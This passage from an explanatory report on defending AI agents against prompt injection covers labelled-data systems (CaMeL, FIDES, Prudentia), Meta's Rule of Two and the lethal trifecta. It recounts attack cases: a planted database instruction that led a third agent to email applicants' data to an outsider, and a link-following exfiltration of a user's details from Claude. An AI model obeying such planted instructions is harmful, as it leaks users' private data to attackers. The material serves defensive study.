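*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. An unprotected agent looks good in them because it acts without asking anyone, but many real agents ask the user before every important action. A fair test would count how often each agent has to ask.

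The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives its planning model the security policies and the labels, so the model can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. The agent can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once. If an email from a colleague lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email and let Prudentia do all ten, whereas another agent would ask for approval ten times.

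They compared four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using the model o3-mini. The basic agent asked before every important action, and the other three asked only when an action failed a policy check:

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
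| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The gap in approvals between Prudentia and FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%).

In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and never needed an approval. It took about as many steps as the basic agent, between five and nine on average. However, the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent could do that without reading any untrusted text, so these tasks were much easier than the invoice task would have been.

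*Bounded Agents*, another 2026 system, reports a smaller drop in performance. With its checks in place and a simulated person approving the actions that needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo fell by 8.6 points.

All of these tests assume that people approve only what they should. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was arguing for Claude Code's auto mode, which decides without asking the user and would have blocked 89% of the commands. Even so, the result makes a design that rarely asks for approval look much safer than one that asks all the time. Each request also needs to show where the data came from, so that the employee with the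 invoice knows that the new account number appears only in the file.

### When one agent instructs another

Labels have to stay attached to data at every handover, and companies are increasingly building systems in which agents give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A lead agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

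The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as untrusted data. Each agent followed its own rules, but the label marking the instruction as untrusted was lost when the lead agent included the summary in its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

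The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The lead agent tells the third agent to "send the attached content", and the content arrives as a labelled value that never reaches the planning model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the new method. On AssetOpsBench, the new method lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 points.

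The attacks in this test were not especially hard to resist. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without any defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work against it. The 0.2% is still informative because all of those attacks succeeded through the same gap between agents.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most companies can't rebuild their agents around labelled data, and people who connect ready-made tools to a chatbot can't do so at all. For them, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

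- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

The Copilot flaw EchoLeak depended on the assistant having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison advises removing at least one of the three, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Anthropic's rule for its Claude chatbot is closer to a record of origin. Claude can open a web address only if the user typed it or a search returned it, so it can't simply follow a planted instruction to build an address containing the user's data and open it.

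An exception in Anthropic's rule let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, city and employer through the links Claude chose to follow. The attacker's site had supplied those links, so their origin was a poor reason to trust them, and Anthropic removed the exception.

The trifecta concerns stolen data. It doesn't cover the invoice, where the loss is a payment to the wrong account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

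- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The invoice-paying agent has all three because it reads a supplier's file, uses the company's bank account and moves money, so the payment goes to a person under both Meta's rule and CaMeL's policy. But CaMeL would let the same agent pay a supplier using the company's own records without asking, whereas the Rule of Two applies to the whole session.

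A designer can assess an agent against the rule in minutes, without labelling any data, but the rule is only a rough guide. Meta's diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), marks any combination of two properties as "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change a public website has only two of them, yet a planted instruction could still make it deface the site. Splitting the work into two sessions doesn't necessarily help. If one session reads the invoice and passes the account number to another that makes the payment, the untrusted value reaches the second session without its label, as happened between the three agents.

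Eleven researchers from organizations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich have described design patterns between these extremes. In their view, the patterns work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). For example, an agent that can only choose among five prepared replies to a customer is much easier to protect than one that can do anything its user asks.

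### If nearly everything is untrusted

The most practical objection to source labels is that they spread. A report based on 20 trusted documents and one outside email is untrusted, and so is anything based on the report. In an office where most work begins with a message from a customer or supplier, nearly every important action could need approval. The basic agent with checks had this problem and completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

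Finer labels help. FIDES can mark the body of an email as untrusted and the date recorded by the mail server as trusted, and it can let a payment agent use untrusted text in a message but not in the account number. Such labels also offer some protection against forged records like those Choi and colleagues planted, because text in the body of an email can't change the label on the real sender's address. But someone has to choose all these labels and policies and keep them up to date, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations.

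Labels cause the least trouble when the user's request contains everything the agent needs to decide what to do. For example, an agent can forward three emails to a colleague, or have the quarantined model summarise them, without letting their contents affect the plan. The most trouble comes when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, as in paying bills, answering customers or following a README. These tasks are among the main reasons for having an agent.

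### When a trusted source is compromised

A label records where data came from, but the source may have changed since the company decided to trust it. An attacker who takes over a colleague's mailbox can send messages with the right address and perhaps a valid signature. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers among the attackers a defence should consider. If the fraudster in the invoice example had edited the company's supplier records, CaMeL would have labelled the new account number as trusted and made the payment.

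Trusting tools and local files because of their origin can also let malicious instructions through. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so Prudentia cannot stop malicious instructions in a tool's own description. A rule that trusted local files and distrusted downloads would have let Codex follow the malicious AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test, because a library created that file on the developer's own computer.

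Labels still reduce the number of places a company has to protect. It can't control what strangers write in emails, but it can restrict who may edit the supplier records and log each change.

### Wrong answers without a forbidden action

Policy checks apply to actions, but an agent can also do harm by giving its user a false answer. Although the quarantined model in CaMeL and FIDES has no tools, the text it reads can still mislead it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes this model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without breaking any rule. Their count of zero successful attacks excludes cases in which planted text changed only the wording of a result, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm.

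OpenAI similarly warns that Lockdown Mode can keep data from leaving ChatGPT but doesn't stop a planted instruction in an uploaded file from making the answer wrong. The agent would also report the wrong total from Li's budget spreadsheet, even if the number carried an untrusted label throughout.

Costa and colleagues note that FIDES allows a company to extend the checks to answers. But a policy that blocked every answer based on untrusted data would stop the agent from summarising any outside document. The agent could instead display the label, telling its user, for example, that a total came from a supplier's spreadsheet. The user would then know which file to open, but not whether the total was right.
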